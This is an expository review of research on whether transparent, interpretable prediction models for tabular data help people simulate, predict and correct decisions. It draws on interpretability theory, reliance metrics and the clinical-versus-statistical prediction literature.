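# Do transparent models help people understand, predict and correct decisions?

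## What transparent models are and what they are meant to do for people

A prediction model for tabular data uses one row of a table to predict an outcome. Each row describes a case, such as a patient, a loan applicant or an apartment. The columns hold features of the case, such as age, income or floor area, and one more column holds the outcome to be predicted. A computer program fits the model to old cases with known outcomes, and the user then applies it to new cases whose outcomes are unknown. The prediction may be a number, a probability or a yes or no. Doctors, judges and lenders often receive it as advice and make the decision themselves.

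A transparent model, also called an inherently interpretable model, is one whose full calculation a person can read and follow. A black-box model is one whose calculation the user either cannot see or cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes secrecy from complexity. Her main example, COMPAS, is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and it is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could read the formula if the company published it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use "tabular" only for data in which each feature is a meaningful predictor on its own, as age is, unlike a single pixel of a photograph. This property makes it possible to build transparent models.

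### The main forms

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues fitted one to apartment sales in New York (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). In their model, each bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price and each square foot adds $1,000.

A points score, or scoring system, is a linear model with small whole numbers as weights, so a person can calculate it without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reprint one that screens for sleep apnea. It adds 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more for an index of at least 40, and it subtracts 6 for being female. A total above 1 counts as a positive screen.

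A decision tree is a branching series of questions with a prediction at the end of each branch. The reader follows one path and can ignore the rest.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the reader checks in order until one applies. Rudin gives an example with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

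A generalized additive model also adds up one contribution per feature, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. The reader finds the height of the curve on each feature's plot, for instance diabetes risk against blood glucose, and adds the heights.

A model can have a transparent form and still be hard to read. Rudin mentions tree-building methods that may use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy, and few people would follow a tree that large. The weights also affect how easy a model is to read. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, it is easy to work out what would keep a score low when the points are 4, 4, 2, 2 and −6, and much harder when they are 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8.

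### How this differs from explaining a black box

The other common approach keeps the black-box model and uses a separate method to explain its output after the model is built. This is called a post-hoc explanation. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature contributed to a given prediction. These methods are unnecessary for a sparse linear model because its weights already show each feature's contribution.

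Someone who reads a points score sees the calculation that produced the prediction, whereas a post-hoc explanation is often a second, simpler model that approximates the original. Rudin notes that the approximation cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. It can also match the original's predictions by using different variables. Her example is a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an approximation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well and lead a defendant to believe that race was the reason, although the model never used it.

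When a post-hoc explanation fails to help people, the explanation may have been wrong. That can't be the reason when a transparent model fails to help, so the cause must be the people, the task or how the model was presented. Experiments on post-hoc explanations are therefore relevant to transparent models only where they concern how people use what they read.

### One score, four abilities

Consider a made-up score with which a clinic predicts missed appointments.

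| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed an appointment in the past year | 3 |
| Booked more than four weeks ahead | 2 |
| Younger than 30 | 1 |
| **Prediction: will miss the appointment** | **total of 4 or more** |

A 26-year-old who missed an appointment last spring and booked two weeks ahead gets 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 points, so the model predicts that he will not turn up. A receptionist who works this out before the computer shows the result is doing forward simulation, which means predicting the model's output for a given case. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) count an answer as correct if it matches the model's output, even if the model is wrong.

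Counterfactual simulation means identifying which changes to a case would change the model's output. If the same patient were 30, his total would fall to 3 and the prediction would change to "will attend". A clean record would lower his total to 1 and also change the prediction. An earlier booking would not change it, because it could only add points.

A 58-year-old woman with no missed appointments who booked last week scores 0, the lowest possible total, so the model predicts that she will attend. But her daughter rang this morning to say that her mother is in intensive care in another city. The prediction is wrong, and none of the score's features could reflect the reason. The daughter's news is private information, which means a fact about the case that the person has and the model does not use. Recognising that the prediction for this patient is wrong is called error detection.

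Deciding when to override the model's recommendation takes more than spotting errors, because most private information is less decisive than news that a patient is in intensive care. Suppose the daughter had said only that her mother's car had broken down. A missed appointment becomes more likely, but the receptionist has to judge how much more likely, then weigh the risk of an empty slot against the risk that the patient arrives by taxi and finds her place gone. Judges face a similar problem with higher stakes. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must factor it in themselves, and some may not know this. One of her arguments for readable models is that users can see such omissions. In the clinic, the receptionist can see from the table that transport is not among the three features, so she at least knows she isn't counting it twice.

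A person can easily be good at forward simulation and bad at error detection. A clerk who knows the score by heart will correctly compute 0 for the woman in intensive care and keep the slot for her, because the score adds up three facts and leaves out the phone call. The converse also happens. A colleague who has never seen the score, and knows only that it predicts attendance, will spot the mistake at once if she took the call. In two experiments on apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict the model's output most easily when they saw a formula with two features, but that seeing a formula made people less likely to correct a gross overestimate.

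### Measuring what people do

When the output is a number, experimenters can measure distances. Let m be the model's prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use three formulas:

- simulation error = |m − uₘ|, where uₘ is the person's guess at what the model will predict;
- deviation = |m − uₐ|, where uₐ is the person's own final estimate of the true value;
- weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is the person's estimate before seeing the prediction and u₂ the estimate afterwards.

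Suppose the model prices an apartment at $900,000. A participant guesses that it will predict $800,000, so her simulation error is $100,000. Her own first estimate of the price is $700,000, and after seeing the prediction she raises it to $850,000, which leaves a deviation of $50,000. She moved $150,000 of the $200,000 between her first estimate and the model's prediction, so her weight of advice is 0.75. Another participant who estimated $850,000 both times has the same deviation but a weight of advice of zero. Participants give estimates before and after seeing the prediction because deviation alone doesn't show how far they moved toward it.

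Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate already equals the model's prediction, because the denominator is then zero. It also uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a person moved towards the prediction or away from it. If the first participant had dropped from $700,000 to $600,000, away from the model's prediction, she would have scored 0.5, the same as if she had moved halfway towards it.

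More importantly, none of the three formulas includes the true price, so whether a high weight of advice is good depends on whether the model was right. If the apartment sold for $950,000, moving her estimate cut the participant's error from $250,000 to $100,000, but if it sold for $750,000, the same move doubled her error from $50,000 to $100,000.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers define over-reliance as following the model when it is wrong, as when the clinic holds the slot for the woman in intensive care, and under-reliance as rejecting the model when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreed method. About half judged only the final decision, which gives credit even to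 people who would have reached the right answer without the advice. About as many counted only the cases in which the person's first decision differed from the advice, and measured how often people switched when the advice was right and how often they kept their own decision when it was wrong.

Keeping those two rates separate matters because the overall score can be high even when people correct no errors. A person who accepts every recommendation from a model that is right 75% of the time relies on it appropriately in 75% of cases but catches none of its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides an example, though it tested written explanations added to AI advice, not transparent models. The explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without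 explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why asking people is not enough

Many studies ask participants whether they trust the model. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, object that trust is an attitude, which a questionnaire can capture, whereas reliance is a behaviour, which needs a measure such as weight of advice. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect behaviour, so a busy receptionist may follow a score she doesn't trust. When researchers confuse the two, their findings may only seem to disagree. Scharowski and colleagues compare an experiment that reported a rise in "trust", measured by how often people followed the machine, with another that reported no change in "trust", measured by a survey scale.

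What people report and what they do are loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of language-model advice, self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with actually following the advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found that questionnaire answers didn't match behaviour in several studies.

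People can even prefer explanations that help them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants recognised its errors better when the explanation showed similar meals, but they trusted and preferred the version that listed ingredients. More trust is not necessarily the aim, either. In the view of Rudin and colleagues, a transparent model lets users decide whether to trust it, and a user who loses trust in a bad model after reading it has used the transparency well.

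### The expectation under test

Readable models are expected to help people make better decisions. In theory, people who can follow a model's calculation know what it takes into account, so they notice when it leaves out or badly weighs something in a particular case. They then overrule the prediction in those cases and accept it in the rest. Each of these steps could fail even if the one before it holds. A clean test keeps the predictions identical and varies only whether people can read the model, since otherwise any gain might come from a more accurate model. If this expectation is right, then compared with people who see only the predictions, people who can also read the model should follow it more often when it is right, overrule it more often when it is wrong, and make better decisions overall.

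### Three levels of evidence

How much a study contributes to such a test depends on who takes part and what they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do it better. It gives the most direct evidence and is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or do the forward and counterfactual simulation described above. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal measure to stand in for readability, such as the number of conditions in a tree, and shows that a new method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that type of model.

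Researchers rarely validate explainability with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability (0.7%) included a study with people. The count covers the whole field, including post-hoc methods, and the keyword search probably missed some papers. Studies that do involve people seldom test the intended users. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments relied on lay people or crowd workers.

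Results from a simplified task may not carry over to the real one. Buçinca and colleagues ran a second version of their meal study in which 183 people saw the same photographs but had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. These participants trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, while people who judged the food themselves had the opposite preference. It seems plausible, as the researchers suggest, that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decision can ignore it.

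## What theory predicts about when transparency can help

### What a formula adds once the prediction is known

Suppose a buyer knows an apartment's size, its number of bathrooms and the price a linear model predicts for it. If she is then given the model's formula, she can see how the model calculated the price from those features. But the formula is the same for every apartment, so she learns no new fact about this one.

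Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a general version of this point. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each outcome occurs with each combination of features, prediction and explanation, and who always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Let R(V) be the average payoff this reasoner gets from seeing information V. If X is the features, Ŷ the prediction and Z any explanation that a fixed procedure computes from the two, then

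R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

Two cases with the same features and the same prediction also have the same explanation, so the explanation can't help tell them apart. This applies to readable formulas as much as to post-hoc explanations. It holds even if the features include private information, because an ideal reasoner already knows how that information and the prediction together relate to the outcome.

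Real people know far less, so someone who knows only that a model is right 80% of the time can still learn from its formula. She may see where it is weak. The apartment formula, for example, adds $350,000 per bathroom whether the home is a studio or a penthouse, so she has reason to doubt its predictions for tiny apartments with several bathrooms. She may also learn something about the subject, since the weights summarise many more past cases than she has seen.

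A transparent model probably helps a receptionist most by showing her whether it already accounts for something she knows. Suppose a score gives a patient a 50% chance of missing his appointment, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that the receptionist knows he has moved to the far side of the city, and that this triples the odds of a miss among otherwise similar patients. If the score ignores distance, the odds become 3 to 1, a 75% chance. If it already includes distance, the chance is still 50%, and tripling the odds would count the move twice.

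Professionals do double count information that they share with an AI. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues on radiologists with AI assistance. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and didn't account for the overlap between the two. Their AI was not a transparent model for tabular data, so the finding doesn't show that a formula would prevent double counting.

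A plain list of the model's inputs would be enough to answer the receptionist's question about distance. But even the full formula wouldn't settle every question of overlap. If the patient has missed an appointment since he moved, the clinic's score gives him 3 points for that, so his total already includes part of the effect of the move, even though distance isn't in the table. The size of that part depends on how distance and missed appointments were related in the old cases, which nobody can work out from the weights.

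### The broken leg

Decisive facts that a person knows but a model lacks are usually called "broken-leg" cues, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very well that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. In 50 of the cases it lacks a decisive fact of this kind, and it gets only 10 of those right. It gets 790 of the other 950 right. Overriding a prediction means choosing the opposite answer, so each override either corrects a wrong prediction or makes a right one wrong.

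| Predictions the person overrides | Right among the 50 | Right among the other 950 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Exactly the 50 | 40 | 790 | 830 |
| The 50 and a random 95 of the others | 40 | about 727 | about 767 |

The 95 extra overrides spoil about 79 right predictions and correct about 16 wrong ones. That loses 63 cases, more than twice what the person gained by spotting every broken leg. More generally, if she overrides a share h of the 50 cases and a random share r of the rest, the expected number of right decisions is

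800 + 30h − 630r.

If she catches every broken leg (h = 1), she breaks even at r = 1/21, or about 45 needless overrides. If she catches only half, she breaks even at about 22.

To help, transparency has to raise h without raising r much. It could raise h by showing the reader that a fact is missing from the model, and it could lower r by showing her that the model has already counted a fact that worries her. But a formula also gives her weights to disagree with, and if she overrides whenever a weight looks odd to her, r goes up. Her overrides among the 950 needn't be random, and they improve decisions if she can pick out cases in which the model is wrong more than half the time. Since the model is wrong in only 17% of the 950, the error rate in the cases she picks would have to be about three times as high, and to find such cases she needs information that isn't in the model.

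The benefit of seeing a model's formula also depends on how obvious the broken leg is. People can tell without the formula that a patient in intensive care will miss her appointment. Seeing the formula should help more with facts that the model might plausibly have included, such as distance from the clinic.

The person who reaches 830 does as well as anyone with her information could, but she scores badly on over-reliance, one of the usual measures. She follows the model in 160 of the 200 cases where it is wrong, a rate of 80%. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to grading reliance by outcomes for this reason. It would call reliance appropriate when a person follows the model in the cases where she should expect it to do better than she would.

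People may have trouble being this selective. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. For example, a shop manager who always weights the two equally would settle on 120 units if the algorithm forecast 100 and she forecast 140. If she knew about a street festival that pushed sales to 140, she would be 20 too low. If her 140 was only a hunch and sales turned out to be 100, she would be 20 too high.

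In their online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and this habit raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, disclosing which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even when the algorithm itself stayed a black box. In a third, an intervention that targeted the habit directly, by pushing people to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, cut the error by 34%. So people can gain a lot from knowing the inputs alone, and the full formula helps only if it reduces error further.

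*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for facts it doesn't use, rather than asking for their own forecast. In the paper's mathematical model, this gives more accurate predictions when human judgment contains random error. People can answer sensibly only if they know what information the algorithm uses, so again knowing the inputs matters more than knowing the weights.

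Bordt and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* that private information and opacity can each make it much harder for a machine to learn to give good advice. By opacity they mean imperfect understanding between person and machine. Publishing a formula removes this opacity in only one direction, because the machine still doesn't know how the person decides.

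### How large the benefit can be

In the example above, people can get at most 830 cases right however the model is presented, assuming that the model makes the best use of its features and that private facts matter only in the 50 cases. People who get 810 right without the formula can therefore gain at most 20 cases from it. People who start at 767 could gain 63, but they would get 33 of those just by accepting every prediction. If they rose from 767 to 800 after seeing the formula, they might have learned to spot the model's errors, or they might only have stopped overriding its predictions.

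Guo and colleagues build on this ceiling to define three quantities. The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), where R(∅) is the payoff from taking the best single action in every case. If answering "yes" every time would be right in 600 of the 1,000 cases, the theoretic value is 0.83 − 0.60 = 0.23. The human-complementary value is R(X) minus the payoff an ideal reasoner could get from seeing only the decisions people make without the explanation. It measures how much useful information those decisions leave out. The behavioural value is how much the explanation changes people's average payoff, which researchers estimate by assigning the explanation at random. The first two values can also help researchers judge whether a study could have found a benefit.

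In a reanalysis of two studies of explanations for text classifiers, the room for improvement differed a lot. In one study, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so the improvement is poor evidence that people understood the model. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information to people's unaided decisions, and the effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

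Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which an explanation could help people who fall short of the theorem's ideal reasoner. Some people can't extract all the information in the features, and a formula could make the important ones easier to use. Others have sound beliefs but choose carelessly, and could use the explanation to estimate whether the prediction is right. A points score could help in both ways, since it shows a busy doctor which few facts to look at. But if the prediction is already on her screen, she can get most of this benefit by accepting it.

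The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, including a useless one. This is one weakness of the measure, but Guo and colleagues regard it as an advantage because researchers then have to check that the task leaves room for improvement before they test anything. Private information is a harder problem because the dataset usually doesn't contain it. Guo and colleagues work around this by adding people's unaided decisions to the model's features and checking whether the ideal reasoner does better. If it does, people know something that isn't in the features.

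### The reader's knowledge of the task

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between knowing what a model will predict, knowing the true answer and knowing whether the model is wrong. The paper proves that an explanation derived only from the model can help people work out its prediction when that prediction is hidden. Once people see the prediction, such an explanation can help them judge the true answer or recognize the model's errors only if they already know something about the task.

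They illustrate this with an alien who sorts news articles by topic without understanding any human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with sport, but not whether the connection is right.

People can use two kinds of task knowledge: whether a feature is relevant, and how it should affect the outcome. In the clinic example, the single point for age changes the 26-year-old's prediction to a missed appointment. A receptionist at a university clinic may know that young patients there are mostly students who live next door and rarely miss appointments. The full formula is more useful to her than a list of inputs, because the list wouldn't show that his age raises his predicted risk or that it decides his case. Someone without her knowledge could add up the same points but would have no reason to doubt them.

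An additive model lets experts check more of the model against what they know, because it has a whole curve for each feature. A doctor who saw predicted diabetes risk fall at the highest glucose readings would suspect a fault in the data, whereas a points score with a single cut-off for glucose could hide the problem. But the doctor has to read several curves to benefit, and a bump that looks wrong to her may reflect a real pattern.

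Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to judge from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw simulated predictions with one feature highlighted as important. They agreed with the predictions 54% of the time when they could read the feature names, and 71% when the names were replaced with "A" and "B". Among the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income, agreement with predictions that fitted the education of the person being judged was 91% when education was highlighted and 84% when age was. Agreement fell to 25% or less when the prediction went against education. Changing the highlighted feature therefore shifted agreement by 7 points, while changing the prediction shifted it by around 60. The researchers measured agreement, not accuracy, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly test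 their theorems.

The proof also assumes that the prediction people see is the best the model can offer, which is often false when the output is only yes or no. The clinic's score predicts a miss for totals of both 4 and 6, but the prediction is less certain at 4, and even the alien could learn from past results that it fails more often there. People can get this information from the score's total or from a black box that displays a probability, so a fair comparison has to give both groups the total or the probability.

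Task knowledge can also be wrong. The receptionist's view of students may be based on a dozen she happens to remember, while the score is based on thousands of patients. Chen and colleagues allow for this, and for explanations that teach people something new. The theory therefore treats knowledge as necessary but doesn't specify how much is enough, or when a reader should trust the weights over her own experience.

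### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld set the stricter condition that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their standard for success is complementary performance, where the person and model together do better than either alone. In their main example, an AI states whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person would have to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds and work only on the mazes where the path fails.

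Fok and Weld's table of earlier studies covers 29 task results, mostly with post-hoc explanations. By their classification, five of the explanations let people check the AI's answer, and all five produced complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not produce it, and in the remaining three people did just as well with predictions and confidence scores alone. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were known to the field, and the five successes involved mazes, trivia and reading questions rather than tabular data.

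The receptionist can easily check that a points score adds up, as in 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, and she can notice that somebody typed the wrong year of birth. But she can't learn from either check whether the patient will turn up. With an additive model, she can likewise confirm the height of every curve and still not know whether the patient will come. The prediction may be wrong even if all the reasons are plausible, or right even if one of them is bad. The outcome also depends partly on chance, which limits what any explanation can do.

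The broken-leg example is a problem for the strict version of this theory. A person who learns that a fact is missing from the model, and overrides it in those 50 cases, reaches 830 and beats the model, even though they could not use the formula to verify an answer. Fok and Weld could reply that the formula and the private fact together allowed a kind of check. But if checking includes everything that helps a person judge a prediction, their theory is close to a tautology. Guo and colleagues also reject the claim that explanations must be verifiable, because a signal that carries little information about the answer itself, such as a warning that the model is unreliable, can still help people make better use of what they know.

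Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. A formula that raised doctors' accuracy from 75% to 79% would not meet it if the formula alone scored 80%, even though patients would be better off. Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions. They think explanations may be more useful for finding faults in a model during development or in an audit, where a reader can look for a bad rule without knowing the outcome of any one case.

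### Predictions for the experiments

These arguments disagree about how demanding the conditions are, but they lead to predictions that experiments can test:

- If the prediction is hidden, people who see a short formula should be better at forward simulation than people who don't, even if they know nothing about the subject.
- If the prediction is visible and nobody has private information, lay people should gain little accuracy from the formula, and they may lose some if it encourages them to override.
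- If people do have private information, disclosing the inputs should improve their decisions. Comparing three groups, who see the prediction alone, the prediction with a list of inputs, or the prediction with the full formula, would show whether the weights add anything.
- People who know the subject should benefit more than people who don't, mainly on errors that come from an irrelevant feature or an implausible weight. Replacing the feature names with letters should remove that advantage.
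- Where a formula does help, overrides should become more frequent in the broken-leg cases and no more frequent elsewhere. A rise in both would look like independent judgment but could easily make decisions worse.

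## Earlier experiments in which people were given the formula

Psychologists compared experts with short, readable formulas for decades before machine learning existed as a field. They called this clinical versus statistical prediction. A prediction is "clinical" if a person of any profession combines the facts in their head, and "statistical" or "mechanical" if a formula or table combines them. In every comparison that Paul Meehl collected for a book in 1954, the formula did at least as well as the experts, even though the experts had extra information in several of them. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about equal in most of the others. People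 seem to be good at gathering information but less good at combining it. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reviews evidence that formulas can beat clinical intuition even when their weights are cruder than the best ones.

If a formula alone tends to beat an expert alone, the obvious next step is to give the expert the formula.

### Psychologists and a five-scale formula

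The best-documented case is a set of judgements that Meehl collected from 29 clinical psychologists and that Goldberg (1970) reanalysed in *Man versus Model of Man*. The psychologists saw only patients' profiles from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire scored on separate scales, and rated each profile in 11 steps from least to most psychotic. The profiles came from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the two groups differed in the pattern of their scores, so adding scales together ought to work badly.

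The formula that Goldberg compared with them does simply add scales together:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

Each abbreviation stands for one MMPI scale, such as Pa for paranoia or Hy for hysteria. A psychologist could calculate the formula on paper in a few seconds, so it is fully transparent. Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

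| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best-fitting weights on all 11 scales | 0.46 |
| Five-scale formula | 0.44 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

None of these figures is high, but the one-line formula scored only 0.02 below the best possible weights and beat every psychologist over the whole set. The best psychologist beat the formula in three of the seven hospital samples, once by a wide margin (0.56 against 0.39). But the best psychologist in one sample wasn't necessarily the best in the next, so a hospital couldn't have known which psychologist to ask.

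Goldberg's analysis also helps to show what a psychologist could gain from being taught the formula. It uses an equation that splits a judge's accuracy, r, into parts:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scales predicts the diagnosis. Rₛ is how well a weighted sum of the scales reproduces the psychologist's own ratings, and it falls when he rates similar profiles differently from one day to the next. G is how closely his weights match the best weights, measured by correlating the predictions from the two sets. C covers everything else he gets right from the profile, such as an informative combination of scores that no weighted sum can express.

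For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. So he lost accuracy both because his weights were off and because he applied them unevenly. Goldberg blamed the unevenness on boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. To measure its effect, he fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and compared the formula's accuracy with the psychologist's. The typical formula scored 0.31 and the typical psychologist 0.28. The formula had the psychologist's mistaken weights but applied them consistently. The gain was small, though, and it disappeared when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

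If the typical psychologist had learned the best weights perfectly, so that G rose to 1, but had still applied them as unevenly as before, his accuracy would have been about 0.40, according to the equation. That would have been a big improvement on 0.28 and better than any of his 28 colleagues. He would still have done worse than if he had just calculated the total from the five scales.

In work published in 1968, Goldberg went further and gave clinicians the results of a formula, but they still did not outperform it. Leli and Filskov found the same in 1984 with clinicians looking for signs of brain damage. At least for the MMPI, Goldberg's figures suggest that the psychologists had almost nothing to add to the formula, though later writers often cite these studies as proof that experts can't be trusted to correct one. The psychologists saw the same 11 scores that went into the formula, so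 they had no private information and could add only the part of their insight that C measures. With C at 0.08, even an ideal combination of the best weights and the typical psychologist's extra insight would raise the correlation from 0.460 to about 0.465, and every unnecessary correction reduced accuracy.

The clinicians' extra insight was still real. In *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, Ganzach (1998) re-examined the same diagnostic problem, identified the rules behind this insight and showed that they predicted the diagnosis, which earlier researchers had missed. But once someone writes down such a rule, it can be added to the model, and the clinician no longer has an advantage.

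A second reason for caution about the 1968 result is that the old argument was about whether experts could beat statistics. Settling that argument doesn't require comparing an open formula with a hidden one, which is the comparison that would show what seeing the weights contributes.

### Who abandons a rule

People may not use a rule even when they can see all of it. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) studied what makes people use or abandon a stated rule when the outcome depends partly on chance. Knowledge of the subject and rewards for accuracy could plausibly matter.

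A reward could backfire if it leads people to try to beat an imperfect rule. Someone who always follows a yes-or-no rule that is right 70% of the time knows she will be wrong 30% of the time. If she tries to avoid those errors by departing from the rule in a random 30% of cases, her accuracy drops to 58% because, as in the broken-leg example, the needless overrides do more harm than the useful ones do good. The more she cares about each case, the harder it may be for her to keep following the rule and accept its known failures.

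Knowing the subject helps people judge whether a rule's weights are sensible, but it also gives them reasons to depart from the rule, some of which will be bad. A baseball fan who is told to bet on the team with the better record can always think of a tired pitcher or a long journey, and she may give such facts too much weight even though she understands the rule perfectly.

### Telling people how the cues relate to the outcome

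Other psychologists were more interested in how people learn to weigh uncertain evidence than in whether they beat a formula. In their standard experiment, called multiple-cue probability learning, a person judges a series of cases from several cues, each of which predicts the outcome imperfectly. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), an association of researchers in this tradition, the experimenter may give outcome feedback after each case, or cognitive feedback, or both. Outcome feedback reveals the right answer, while cognitive feedback tells people about the relationships between cues, outcomes and judgements.

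The right answers alone might not be enough. If a patient with 0 points on the clinic's score for missed appointments doesn't turn up, the receptionist can't tell whether the score underrates something or this was just one of the few low-scoring patients who happen to miss. Ten patients wouldn't settle it either. She would need hundreds, and an excellent memory, to work out for herself that a missed appointment in the past year deserves three times as many points as being under 30, which she can read in one line of the table.

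In a review published in 1989, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided cognitive feedback into three components. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, used the same division when they asked which component affects performance. For the receptionist, the three would look something like this:

- Task information describes how the cues relate to the outcome: a past miss counts for 3 points, early booking for 2 and youth for 1.
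- Cognitive information describes her own habits: in her last 200 guesses she gave youth as much weight as a past miss.
- Functional validity information describes how her judgements relate to reality: her guesses correlated 0.3 with who turned up.

The 1989 review pointed to task information as the component of feedback that improves judgement. This is the most favourable finding for transparency in the older literature, because the weights of a transparent model are task information. A person who reads them gets the kind of feedback that seems to work, before making any mistakes. This should raise G, the term in Goldberg's equation for the match between the person's weights and the best ones. The typical psychologist's G was well below its maximum.

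The finding is harder to apply to models in use today because people in these experiments had to make the judgement themselves, without seeing a computed prediction. Telling them the weights gave them information they couldn't have got any other way. The research therefore supports showing people a formula instead of leaving them to learn from experience, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of showing them a formula alongside its prediction.

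Knowing the weights does not always help either. A report in the Brunswik Society newsletter describes studies in which observers judged how much rapport other people had with each other. The observers relied most on how expressive those people were, even in situations where expressiveness was a poorer guide. They improved when they received outcome feedback, but not when the experimenters told them which cues to use for the best accuracy. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that the observers apparently couldn't carry out a set policy on purpose.

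That is the reverse of the usual result, and the type of material being judged may explain it. An observer has to pick expressiveness out of a stream of talk and gesture before she can give it less weight, and she may be unable to stop noticing it. In tabular data the cues are already separate numbers, so following instructions is mostly arithmetic. Readers of a transparent model therefore have an advantage over the rapport judges, but only if they do the arithmetic. If they glance at the weights and then rely on intuition, their task may be closer to judging rapport.

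Telling people how well they are performing is not a safe substitute either. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effects from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Their analysis covers feedback in general rather than judgements from cues, so it is only loosely relevant to the receptionist, but it is a good reason to test any feedback before giving it to people who make important decisions.

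### Learning from a formula and supervising one

In the cognitive feedback experiments, people score higher the closer their judgements come to the best weights. A receptionist who has memorised the clinic's three weights will succeed in this sense. When the computer breaks down, she'll be better at double-booking the right slots and sending reminders to the right patients than a colleague who has only years of experience.

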